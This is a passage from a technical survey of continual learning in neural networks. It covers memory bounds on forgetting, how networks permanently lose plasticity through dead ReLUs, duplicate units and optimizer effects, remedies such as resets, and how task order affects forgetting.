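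The theorem also assumes that the learner keeps only candidates that meet the standard and never adds one back. Perfect memory can take much less space than storing all the data, since it concerns only the solutions that remain. Chen and colleagues read the result as a lower bound of order $db$ for learners whose answer must belong to the hypothesis class. This bound is about the size of one function and does not grow with the number of tasks.

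Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, turn the requirement into a procedure. They assume that at least one parameter setting minimizes the loss on every task. The ideal continual learner starts with the set $\mathcal{K}_0$ of all parameter settings and keeps only those that do best on each new task:

$$\mathcal{K}_t = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{K}_{t-1}} L_t(w)$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on task $t$. Under the assumption, every setting in $\mathcal{K}_t$ is optimal for all the tasks so far, so the learner never forgets, whatever order the tasks come in. The learner must store the whole set or something equivalent, such as all the past data and losses. If it kept only part of the set, the next task might rule out every setting it kept.

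Whether a learner can store $\mathcal{K}_t$ in limited memory depends on the shape of the set. In linear regression, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is a flat space, so the learner can describe it with one solution and a list of the directions that remain free. Peng and colleagues note that this description never grows from task to task. A fixed memory is therefore enough for any number of jointly realizable linear tasks, assuming exact arithmetic. However, like the full Fisher matrix, the description can need almost as many numbers as the square of the number of weights, or about 4 terabytes for a million weights.

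This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because jointly realizable linear tasks can contain only a limited number of independent facts. Once the learner has seen as many independent examples as there are weights, only one solution is left, and it determines all later labels. In the construction by Chen and colleagues, the functions that remain possible have no comparably short description.

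Peng and colleagues say their learner is currently "not realizable" for deep networks, because computing all the minimizers of even one task is too hard.

Knoblauch and colleagues also raise a computational obstacle. They argue that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. A learner that always finds a common solution can tell whether two solution sets overlap, and they cite results showing that this is hard to decide when the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (bodies with flat sides).

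Their example does not support the claim of computational hardness. It is a linear model that must predict every label to within $\epsilon$, so each training example confines the weights to a slab between two parallel planes. If the learner has kept the slabs, finding a point inside all of them is a linear program, which well-known algorithms solve efficiently. The case for hardness is better for neural networks, where fitting a single dataset can already be NP-hard, but that difficulty does not come from learning in sequence.

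Peng and colleagues avoid the decision problem by assuming that a common solution exists, but the learner must still find it.

### What it costs to escape

Real tasks may share structure, and the counting argument fails where they do. Suppose that the thousand labelings all follow one list of 100 labels, with a random 5% of the labels flipped in each task. The sequence then contains about 29,000 bits instead of 100,000, and a learner with 50,000 bits of memory could in principle keep everything. The theorem of Chen and colleagues, however, holds even though its tasks share a complete solution. Shared structure helps only if the learner can recognize and compress it before knowing what the later tasks will be, and an opponent who chooses the labels need not provide any such structure.

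Both theorems assume a fixed memory, so they do not apply to a model that is allowed to grow, but such a model needs more memory with every task. The random labelings require only 100 more bits per task. A learner that adds a network of a billion parameters for each task, at two bytes per parameter, needs 2 terabytes for a thousand tasks.

Storing old data has the same effect, because an archive counts as memory, but retraining on it requires more computation. A learner that retrains on everything after each of 1,000 tasks processes 500,500 tasks' worth of data instead of 1,000. An archive that is available only during training may also not be enough. It helps with the tasks of Chen and colleagues, where the final answer is short, but a model of 50,000 bits cannot hold the random labels however often it trains on them, so it would need access to the archive when it answers. Repeated passes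 remove the need for an archive only if the same tasks come up again.

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, summarizes these options as a triangle. With enough independent tasks, a learner cannot combine zero forgetting, a fixed number of parameters, and updates that use only the current data and the previous parameters. Replay drops the restriction on data, and growing networks add parameters. Hypernetworks, which generate a separate set of weights for each task from a signal that identifies it, are not an exception, although Cheng claims they are. A hypernetwork's own weights are also a finite state, and in Cheng's scheme they come from training on all the tasks jointly.

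One can also accept the theorems but question whether they matter. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, report a 2023 argument that losing information is not "catastrophic" if the information never becomes relevant again. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) similarly defines forgetting as discarding information that would have helped to predict the future. By that standard, a learner that discards a thousand random labelings has forgotten nothing if it is never tested on them again.

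The objection is convincing when the learner can tell what later tasks will require, but Li gives a small example in which it can't. A record contains two independent bits, and only one of them affects current behavior. Deleting the other doesn't change current behavior, but if a later task depends on that bit, no update can restore it without new data. In the construction by Chen and colleagues, the learner finds out which old points matter only at the final task. An opponent who chooses the later tasks can always pick one that depends on information the learner has discarded.

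The memory bounds also explain little of the forgetting on standard benchmarks. In Cheng's experiments on Split MNIST, elastic weight consolidation ended with an average accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 18.7% for naive training and 85.9% for replay. Cheng attributes the failure of elastic weight consolidation to exhausted capacity. This seems unlikely, because even if all 60,000 training labels were random, they would hold only about 200,000 bits, or two bits for each parameter of a network with 100,000 parameters. Knoblauch and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation, which is that replay keeps an approximate record of the old tasks, while a penalty on changing the weights, as in elastic weight consolidation, relies on a guess about where the solutions of old and new tasks overlap.

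## How a network can become permanently unable to learn

A learner whose memory is full can still learn new tasks by forgetting old ones. Losing the ability to learn is a different failure, and in a small enough network a single training example can cause it. In this section, "loss" means loss on the current task.

### One unit and one bad example

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get its pre-activation. It outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest such network has one input and one unit:

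$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\;wx+b)$$

Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an earlier task left the parameters at $a=w=1$ and $b=0$, so the network outputs $x$. The next task has one example, the input 1 with the label −10. The network outputs 1, so its error is 11. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to each of the three parameters is 11. One gradient step of size 0.5 lowers each of them by 5.5, to $a=-4.5$, $w=-4.5$ and $b=-5.5$.

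The pre-activation now lies between −10 and −5.5 for every input between 0 and 1. The unit outputs zero for all of these inputs, even after small changes to the parameters, so every derivative is zero whatever the label. Gradient descent therefore can't change the network on any task with inputs in this range. The network has completely lost plasticity for these tasks, including the old one, so getting the old data back would not help. Neither task was too hard for the unit, since $a=-10$, $w=1$, $b=0$ fits the new example.

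An input from outside the range can still revive the unit, because its pre-activation is positive for inputs below about −1.22. If the input −2 has the label −20, one more step of the same size gives $w=-23.6$ and $b=4.1$, and the unit responds again to inputs between 0 and 0.17.

Smaller steps don't prevent the damage. At step size 0.01, six presentations of the fatal example leave $w\approx0.49$ and $b\approx-0.51$, and the unit is dead on the whole range. It dies even in the limit of infinitely small steps. Because the input is 1, $w$ and $b$ always receive the same gradient, so $w-b$ stays at 1. The quantity $a^2-w^2-b^2$ also stays at its starting value of zero. Together these constraints keep the output weight $a$ positive, but fitting the label requires a negative one. Training can only lower $w+b$ until $w=\tfrac12$ and $b=-\tfrac12$, where the unit's output is zero.

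### From one unit to a layer

The next network has two units whose output weights have opposite signs, and an output bias $c$, a constant added to the network's output. The example is again the input 1 with the label −10, and the step size is 0.5.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit $(a, w, b)$ | (1, 1, 0) | (−4, −4, −5) | (−4, −4, −5) |
| Second unit $(a, w, b)$ | (−1, 1, 0) | (−6, 6, 5) | (329.5, −177, −178) |
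| Output bias $c$ | 0 | −5 | 25.5 |
| Output for the input 1 | 0 | −71 | 25.5 |

The first step kills only the first unit, but it strengthens the second so much that the output overshoots to −71. Correcting this large error then kills the second unit too. Very small steps would avoid the overshoot, but training on the label −10 and then on a task with the label +10 would still kill both units.

The output bias can still be trained. Each further step halves its distance from the label, so the network still learns to output −10. On a task with several different labels, its output would settle at their average. The network therefore loses all plasticity only for tasks on which no constant output would lower the loss.

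A dead unit in a layer that still has active units is less serious than a dead layer, since an update to an earlier unit may revive it, as *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks* (2022) notes. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) observes that ReLUs often become inactive during training but rarely stay inactive throughout. In a plain feedforward network, a dead layer prevents this recovery because earlier layers receive their gradients only through it. Connections that bypass the layer would let gradients reach the earlier layers, so recovery would remain possible.

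A network can also be dead before training starts. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) reports an earlier argument that the probability of this approaches one as a ReLU network gets deeper.

The calculation for two units doesn't prove that every network has a task sequence that would permanently stop it from learning. An example changes only the units that respond to it, so to disable a wide layer, an attacker needs examples that together reach every unit without reviving the dead ones.

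### Which safeguards work

Limiting the size of each update slows the attack but does not prevent it. Gradient clipping, for instance, scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the one-unit network permanently stops learning after two presentations instead of one.

Changing the activation function can keep a unit's gradient from becoming exactly zero. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number, typically 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. After the fatal step, the unit would still receive gradients at 1% of their usual strength. Learning can be very slow in a deep network, since a signal that passes through three such layers on the negative side shrinks by a factor of a million. Kumar and colleagues describe another variant, the concatenated ReLU, which outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for a pre-activation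 x. One of the two is always active, but the next layer then has twice as many inputs.

Layer normalization rescales the pre-activations of a layer, separately for each input, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Some of them must then be positive, so the layer can't go completely silent. But the usual version also multiplies each normalized value by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, and these can undo the protection. In a layer of 100 units, no normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. If a unit's scale is 1 and its shift falls below −9.95, the unit is silent on every possible input. Joudaki and colleagues observe that in practice the learned scales and shifts often keep units in a responsive range, but this isn't guaranteed when the data is adversarial.

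### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki and colleagues define the traps mentioned earlier as regions where the gradient is tangent to the region at every point. Infinitely small gradient steps therefore stay inside. Steps of ordinary size can leave a curved region but not a flat one, and both kinds of trap in their main theorem are flat.

One kind of trap contains frozen units, which are saturated on every input they receive, though the rest of the network may keep learning. The theorem assumes that these units stay saturated, so an unusual input can let them learn again, as the input −2 did in the one-unit network.

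The other kind contains duplicate units, which, as noted earlier, stay duplicates whatever the data. They need not have identical weights. Suppose that two neighboring layers each contain a pair of duplicates, and that the weights between the pairs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both units in the first pair have the same output, and each unit in the second pair receives 4 times that output. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, each unit in the first pair receives 4 times a common error signal. All four weights therefore have the same gradient, and the row and column sums stay equal after every step. If every group has $n$ duplicates, training can change the weights along only about $1/n^2$ of the original dimensions.

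To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, doubled every layer's width by duplicating its units, and continued training for 500 more passes. In a fully connected network, the duplicates never separated under plain stochastic gradient descent or under Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

An even simpler network, the linear model $f(x)=awx$, can permanently stop learning after one training step. Suppose $a=w=1$ and the network is trained on the input 1 with the label −1. The error is 2, so one gradient step of size 0.5 sets both weights to zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both stay at zero whatever examples follow. The model $f(x)=wx$ can represent the same functions and doesn't have this problem. Kumar and colleagues mention a milder form in larger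 networks, where units whose incoming and outgoing weights are close to zero learn very slowly.

Whether a network can leave a trap is a separate question from whether data can drive it in:

| Trap | Holds for every input? | Can data drive a network in? | Does a little noise free it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | not usually | yes, one example can be enough | rarely |
| Duplicate units | yes | close to it, but exact entry is unproved | often |
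| All weights zero in $f(x)=awx$ | yes | yes, with a step of exactly the right size | yes |

Dead ReLUs are easy to create because the dead region is large. For three-eighths of the directions in which the pair $(w,b)$ can point, the one-unit network's ReLU outputs zero on every input between 0 and 1. The region's size also makes it hard to leave by chance. If noise moved each weight by about 0.01 at every step, $b$ would need on the order of 300,000 steps to drift from −5.5 to zero. Joudaki and colleagues add noise proportional to the length of the gradient, so it would have no effect in a network whose gradient is exactly zero.

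The trap of duplicate units, by contrast, is hard to enter. If the activation function is smooth, gradient descent with infinitely small steps can't enter it in a finite time, because the path it follows is unique both forward and backward in time. A path that is inside the trap at one moment must always have been inside. Training can at most bring the units closer and closer together. Escape is easier, because any small difference between duplicates can grow. In the single-step escape described earlier, the noise was only 1% of the gradient's length, though vision transformers did not move far from the trap afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separates duplicates by giving them different updates.

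In the linear network, the weights grow quickly once noise moves them off zero in the right direction. If both weights are $10^{-8}$ and the input 1 has the label 1, they grow by 50% per step and reach normal size after about 45 steps.

Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes networks toward having duplicate and frozen units. Late in training on a classification task, a network compresses its internal features toward one direction per class, which makes many units alike. They also prove that a nonlinear layer increases the diversity of its features unless the correlations between them are already 0, 1 or −1. But the theorem covers a single pass through a layer and does not prove that training leads to a trap.

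Their experiments on 40 tasks of five image classes each support the argument, because dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. But they counted a unit as dead if its output was practically zero on more than 95% of examples, and two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their outputs exceeded 0.95. A unit that responds to 4% of examples would count as dead but still receives gradients from them, so these counts show only that networks came near the traps.

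Noise does not always help. Joudaki and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Feng Chen and others in which the randomness of ordinary stochastic gradient descent pulled networks toward duplicate units. Whether a disturbed network moves away from the trap depends on how the loss curves around it. If the loss rises in every direction out of the trap, gradient descent pushes the network back in.

### Slower ways to lose plasticity

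A network can learn more and more slowly without entering an exact trap. If every task gets the same limited amount of training, a network that learns slowly enough does as badly as one that cannot learn at all.

**Growing weights.** When a normalization layer follows a layer of weights, multiplying all those weights by a constant does not change the output. Large weights then need large updates to change the function. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this with an effective learning rate, which for gradient descent is

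$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For Adam, the denominator is $\|\theta\|$.

In such a layer, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so without weight decay every gradient step makes the weights longer. If $G$ is the length of the gradient at weights of length 1 and it stays constant, then after many steps $t$ the effective learning rate is about $1/(G\sqrt{2t})$. Learning becomes ten times slower after a hundred times as many steps, but it never stops. The adversary can do much more damage if the labels are unbounded. With learning rate $\eta$, one example with an enormous label could produce a gradient with $\eta G=100$, which would increase the squared length of the weights from 1 to 10,001 and make learning about 10,000 times slower in a single step.

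Without normalization, weight growth can limit itself, though not in a helpful way. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained several networks for 15 million steps on images whose random labels changed repeatedly. The weights of networks without normalization grew quickly at first, then stopped because saturated units no longer passed gradients back.

A method called normalize-and-project prevents the slowdown by rescaling each layer's weights to their original length after every step. This holds the effective learning rate steady even on adversarial data, but it does not guarantee that the network can learn. In 2025, Lyle and colleagues added a rule that temporarily raises the rate, for example when a change in the loss signals a new task. The increase has to be temporary because fine adjustments need small steps.

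**Shifted pre-activations.** After an abrupt change of labels, a classifier first has to become less confident in its old predictions. In the 2024 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, the early updates often moved a unit's pre-activation in the same direction for all inputs. As a result, some units output zero for every input, while others became active for every input, which turns a ReLU into a linear function of its inputs. Gradients still pass through a linear unit, but a network with only such units can learn only linear functions. Some units recovered later in training.

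In principle, a sequence could complete this process by silencing a whole layer. The experiments suggest that abrupt changes do the most harm. Lyle and colleagues compared sequences with the same total number of label changes and found that re-randomizing 1% of the labels at a time did little damage, while re-randomizing larger fractions caused a much faster decline. By contrast, the sequence that makes a linear learner forget almost everything consists of thousands of tiny changes. An adversary may therefore need different sequences to cause forgetting and to stop learning.

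Large labels also slow learning without killing any units. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers with a large constant added. The networks then had trouble fitting new numbers, and a larger constant made this worse. The networks represented the constant along one direction of their features, which overwhelmed all the others. Layer normalization reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a reinforcement learning task, the problem disappeared under one setting when the network predicted which of several ranges a value fell in instead of the value itself.

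**Oversized steps in Adam.** Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Once a network has memorized a task, both averages are close to zero. If all the labels then change, the gradients jump, and the numerator adjusts faster than the denominator, so the steps become too large. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues showed this on MNIST images with random labels. After the labels changed, Adam with default settings diverged and saturated most of the network's ReLUs. The network then failed on a task that a new network could solve perfectly.

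With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the step for any weight is at most about 7.3 times its nominal size. Steps this large can still do harm because many weights can move together. If a unit has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and the nominal step is 0.001, the unit's pre-activation can fall by up to 5.7 in one step.

Lyle and colleagues restored stability by making the second average adapt faster and increasing a small constant in the denominator. If both decay rates were 0.9, no step could exceed its nominal size. That would prevent sudden divergence, but repeated small steps can also kill a unit, as in the one-unit network.

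**Loss of curvature.** In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) propose that whenever a network loses plasticity, the loss function of a new task becomes flat in more and more directions. They measure this with the effective rank of the function's matrix of second derivatives, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of its curvature.

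They found counterexamples to other explanations for the loss of plasticity. They trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images with periodically shuffled labels and repeated the experiment 30 times. ReLU networks lost plasticity, but so did leaky ReLU networks, which have no dead units and whose updates grew instead of shrinking. A penalty that kept the features diverse did not prevent the loss. A deep linear network kept its plasticity even though its weights also grew.

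The matrix is too large to compute, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate it from the gradients of single examples. Their estimate measures how many independent directions those gradients take. If all the gradients point the same way, the network can't fit the examples separately. A network with a dead layer and a surviving output bias is an extreme case, since training on any example can change only the constant output. Curvature loss can therefore become almost complete. However, the evidence that it accompanies plasticity loss is experimental, and nobody has proved which task sequences cause it.

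These mechanisms are partly independent, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. In 2024 tests by Lyle and colleagues, layer normalization and weight decay together kept networks trainable through various artificial task changes, but none of the tasks came from an adversary.

### Remedies and their guarantees

Weight decay limits weight growth by pulling all weights toward zero, but it can't revive a dead ReLU, because shrinking $w$ and $b$ by the same factor never changes the sign of $wx+b$.

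Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, prove a stronger negative result for a single ReLU whose output weight is fixed at 1 and whose inputs are normally distributed. The adversary knows the unit's current weights, which may come from an earlier task, and chooses another ReLU as its target. If the unit's current bias is not positive, the adversary can choose a target that is active only on inputs for which the unit outputs zero. The correct output is then zero wherever the unit is active, so training only reduces its output. They prove that, for small enough steps, the unit's average loss during training always exceeds that of a unit that outputs zero for every input. This holds with or without weight decay, provided the decay is not extremely strong.

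The unit in this theorem need not ever be dead, since some inputs can still activate it. The theorem is a worst-case result about a particular learner and covers only one unit.

Kumar and colleagues pull the weights toward their initial values $\theta_0$ by adding the penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss. When a unit is dead, its weights receive a gradient only from this penalty, so they drift back toward their initial values. If the one-unit network started at $a=w=1$, $b=0$, its unit becomes active again once the drift has undone ten-elevenths of the step that killed it. With $\lambda=0.001$ and a step size of 0.5, this takes about 2,400 steps.

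The dead unit therefore recovers, provided that it was active at initialization and the penalty stays in place. But the adversary can present the fatal example again every two thousand steps or so. The adversary can also exploit the fixed starting point. In the setting of Farias and Jozefiak, the penalty could pull the unit back to the weights that the target was chosen to defeat. Kumar and colleagues support their method with experiments on image tasks and offer no worst-case theorem.

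A known starting point is less of a problem if the method adds randomness. Shrink-and-perturb periodically multiplies all weights by a number below 1 and adds random noise, so old damage fades while the noise supplies new features. The adversary can't predict the noise, but it can still choose later tasks in response to the resulting weights.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces individual units instead. In Joudaki and colleagues' implementation, the method keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on how much its output varies, how strongly it affects the next layer and how easily its incoming weights can change. It regularly replaces a small fraction of the least useful units. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so that it does not disturb the network's output. Because a new unit contributes nothing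 at first, the method protects it from replacement until it reaches a minimum age.

Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on 5 million examples from a slowly changing regression task. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the loss rose and the features became less diverse. Both trends reversed when training switched to continual backpropagation halfway through. However, an attacker can still silence the whole layer by silencing units faster than the method replaces them, for example one every 50 steps when the method replaces one every 100.

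A worst-case guarantee does exist for an idealized form of resetting. In a second theorem, Farias and Jozefiak give a single ReLU an oracle that reports when its average output falls below a threshold. The learner then draws new random weights. If the adversary chooses the target after seeing the first random weights, the expected average loss after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2\ln T}{T}$$

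where $d$ is the number of inputs. The adversary knows the starting weights but not the later draws, and some of those draws give the unit a useful starting point.

The guarantee assumes that the oracle has access to the unit's true average output, that the random weights have the right length relative to the target, and that the target's bias is not too negative. The theorem covers only one target, starting from random weights. It does not cover a network with many units, or a long sequence in which each task starts from the previous task's final weights.

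In practice, a method has to infer from the data that a unit is dead. Farias and Jozefiak count how many examples have passed since the unit last responded and compare this with the usual gaps between its responses. With a threshold of 1%, their method would reset a unit that normally responds to half of all examples after about 8 examples without a response, and a unit that normally responds to 1% of examples after about 460. They prove that this type of rule gives the best balance between false alarms, missed dead units and delay in a simple statistical model where a healthy unit responds at a constant rate.

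Resetting inactive units can erase what a network has learned, because a unit that is silent on the current task may still be essential for an old one. An attacker who knows the reset rule can trigger it by sending a short run of harmless-looking examples that do not activate the unit.

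## Unlucky sequences without an attacker

The worst cases described so far need an attacker who knows the learner and designs data to harm it. Ordinary training involves no attacker, yet networks still forget old tasks and become harder to train. Researchers have measured how bad this gets on sequences drawn at random, taken from standard benchmarks or, in a few experiments, arranged by a rule. They did not search all possible sequences, so their worst result is only a lower bound on the worst case.

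### New training moves the weights in harmful directions

When a network has just learned a task, its weights are close to a minimum of the loss on that task. The loss there is almost flat in most directions, so the weights can move a long way without raising it much, but it rises steeply in a few. A random change would move the weights very little along the steep directions, because there are so few of them among millions. If training on a new task changed the weights at random, the network would therefore forget very little.

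Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that new training does not miss them. (This Peng is not the one who wrote about the ideal continual learner.) Forgetting here is the rise in the training loss on the old task. Their measure of alignment is

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\,/\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(H)/N}$$

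where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that the new task makes to the $N$ weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The numerator is the curvature of the old loss along the update. The denominator is the average curvature over all directions, which is what a random update would meet on average. An alignment of 1 therefore means that the update does no more harm than a random one of the same size. Close to a minimum, forgetting is roughly

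$$\tfrac12\;\alpha\;\|\Delta\theta\|^2\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{N}$$

so it grows in proportion to the alignment.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 1 in 600 directions and is flat in all others. A random update has 0.06% of its squared length in the 600 steep directions. An update with 10% of its squared length there has an alignment of 167 and causes 167 times as much forgetting as a random update of the same length. Peng and colleagues measured similar shares in real networks, where nearly 10% of the new task's update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. Real curvatures are far from equal, and the measured alignment was around 1,000 and stayed high throughout the first 80 steps of training on the new task.

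They found this alignment in three quite different settings. In one, three types of image network learned ten classes from CIFAR-100 and then ten others. In another, multilayer linear networks learned handwritten digits and then the same digits after a random rotation of their 784-dimensional pixel space. In the third, networks learned to classify images and then to judge the sentiment of sentences. Random updates of the same size caused negligible forgetting in comparison. The formula above closely matched the rise in the old task's loss early in training on the new task, but accounted for only part of the rise later.

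The paper calls the alignment "adversarial" because the update resembles an attack on the network's weakest points, although nobody chose the new task for that purpose. Ordinary training still doesn't produce the most harmful update of its size, because about nine tenths of the update's squared length lies outside the steepest 0.06% of directions. If the old loss is nearly flat in those other directions, someone who could set the weights directly could cause at least ten times as much forgetting with an update of the same length. An attacker who controls only the data has less freedom to choose the update.

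### Why the update finds the steep directions

For the new task's update to align with the old task's steep directions, information about the old task must reach the new one. Similar data could carry it, but the alignment also appeared when training moved from images to sentences. The training algorithm and the architecture keep no record of the old task, so Peng and colleagues conclude that the weights carry the information.

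For example, suppose a small network has 100 hidden units, but after the old task the network's output depends on only one of them, because the outgoing weights of the other 99 are zero. In the first layer, only the weights leading into that one unit matter to the old task. Errors at the output reach a hidden unit through its outgoing weight, so the new task's first update to that layer can change only these same weights. A random change to the layer would have only about 1% of its squared length in them.

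Trained networks are rarely so extreme, but weight decay pushes them in this direction. It leaves each layer with a weight matrix of low effective rank, so only a few combinations of units carry most of the signal. Signals for the old and new tasks then pass through the same few combinations in both the forward and backward passes.

For networks with $L$ linear layers of $d\times d$ weights, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the alignment at the first step of new training:

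$$\alpha \;\gtrsim\; \frac{N}{2d\,\operatorname{erank}\!\left(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\right)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the singular values of the correlation between the old task's inputs and labels, and the effective rank (erank) is roughly the number of large ones. For digits with 784 pixels and ten classes, at most ten singular values are nonzero, so the bound is at least 78 with two layers. With one layer the exponent is zero, so all 784 directions count equally and the bound drops to ½, which requires no alignment. The experiments showed the same jump between one layer and two, and stronger alignment in deeper networks.

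The linear model in the worst-case theorems has only one layer, so it lacks this source of forgetting, and its forgetting depends entirely on the data. In a deep network, even a new task unrelated to the old one tends to disturb what the old task depends on. The derivation covers only linear layers, the first training step, and a new task that is a random rotation of the old one, so the evidence for ordinary networks is experimental.

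The explanation also suggests a remedy, gradient projection, which limits how much a new task can disturb each layer's response to old inputs. It records the directions occupied by each layer's inputs during the old task and removes those directions from every new update. In the experiments this reduced the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100. It works less well in the first layers, where old inputs can fill almost every direction, so a strict projection would block nearly all new learning. Peng and colleagues add a second projection, called backGP, which removes the directions that old error signals occupied while passing backward through the network.

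They tested it on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, starting from a gradient projection method called NSCL. They also added spectral regularization, a penalty that keeps the singular values of each weight matrix close to 1 and so counteracts low rank. Forgetting in this table is a drop in accuracy, measured by backward transfer.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
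|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 89.3% | 76.0% | −14.0 points |
| NSCL with spectral regularization | 93.1% | 82.9% | −10.7 points |
| The same with backGP | 91.2% | 90.3% | −0.9 points |

The second projection almost eliminated forgetting but lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by about two points. That drop would presumably be much larger on a sequence designed to fill the remaining free directions quickly, but the experiments used only standard benchmarks.

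### How much the order of tasks matters

An unlucky order can cause extra forgetting even if every task in it is harmless. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, were among the first to measure this in neural networks. Like Chaudhry and colleagues, they measure forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy on each task. In their simplest experiment, a small network learned three tasks, each of which was to sort images of stripes into two categories. Swapping the last two tasks changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points over 21 sets of tasks. In a similar experiment with six tasks, retraining with a new random seed but the same order changed it by only 0.5 percentage points.

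They then looked for good and bad task orders. They measured the distance from one task to another by training a network on the first task and calculating the curvature of its loss in the direction of the first gradient step toward the second. An order is a route through all the tasks, and its length is the sum of the distances. The longest route caused the least forgetting, although they had expected the shortest route to do so.

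| Data | Tasks | Forgetting on the shortest route, compared with random order | Forgetting on the longest route, compared with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 6 | +0.047 | −0.021 |
| MNIST | 5 | +0.046 | −0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | +0.063 | −0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | +0.009 | −0.026 |

The longest route caused significantly less forgetting than the shortest in all four cases, but it differed significantly from a random order only on MNIST. The shortest route was never significantly worse than random. These differences are modest compared with what theory allows. But Bell and Lawrence trained on only three orders for each set of tasks, and ten tasks have 3.6 million possible orders.

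A difference in measures may explain why their result seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' finding that high curvature along an update causes forgetting. Peng and colleagues divide by the squared length of the update, but Bell and Lawrence do not, so their distance is also large when the gradient is long. A long route may therefore consist mostly of very different tasks, not of tasks that target each other's weak points. Bell and Lawrence suspect that the longest route helps because neighboring tasks share less of the network's internal representation. In a second experiment that supports this, they measured distance using the known parameters of the stripe tasks, and the longest route again caused 0.056 less forgetting than the shortest.

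Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, explain this pattern in a linear model. They generate each task's inputs and labels from a few hidden factors, and control how similar the inputs of any two tasks are. Let $C$ be the table of these similarities, with the tasks listed in the order of training, and let $U$ be the part of the table above its diagonal. If the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, and the tasks all derive their labels from the factors in the same way, the expected squared error after the last task, added up over all tasks, is

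$$\left\|\mathbf{1}^\top\left(I-(I+U)^{-1}C\right)\right\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Rearranging the tasks moves different similarities above the diagonal, and so changes the error.

One of their examples has five tasks, A to E, that form a chain. Neighbors in the chain have some similarity, say 0.5, tasks two places apart have its square, 0.25, and so on. An untrained model has an error of 1 on each task, and a single model could solve all five. The formula gives these errors at the end of training:

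| Order | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.61 |
| A, E, C, D, B | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Going straight along the chain is among the worst orders, although it looks the gentlest. Each new task requires a correction in the same direction, and each correction also affects the earlier tasks. These side effects add up until the output on task A is almost 50% too high. Small, similar steps also add up to a large error in the adversarial sequence of lines in a plane. The other order jumps straight to the far end of the chain, which leaves less to correct later. Li and Hiratani compared all 120 orders of the five tasks and report that the error of the worst order is about seven times that of the best.

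Two rules of thumb follow from the model. The first is to order tasks from least to most typical, where a typical task is one that is similar to the rest. The second is to put dissimilar tasks next to each other, which is Bell and Lawrence's longest route. The first rule assumes that tasks are positively correlated on average, and the second assumes that there are enough tasks. Picking the best next task at each step can miss the best overall order. In one example, an order started out worse than average but became better than average around the fourth task.

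Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on image classification with Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly in sets of five two-class tasks. They estimated the similarity of two tasks by how well a network trained on one performed on the other without further training. Both rules led to higher final accuracy than their opposites and the average random order. The sevenfold gap, however, comes from the linear model, for which they could calculate the error of every order.

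To use either rule, the engineer needs data from every task in advance and must train on each one to estimate the similarities. A learner that takes tasks as they come cannot choose their order, so whether it gets a good one is a matter of luck. A smooth, natural-looking order, such as the one produced by a camera moving gradually from one region to the next, may be unlucky.

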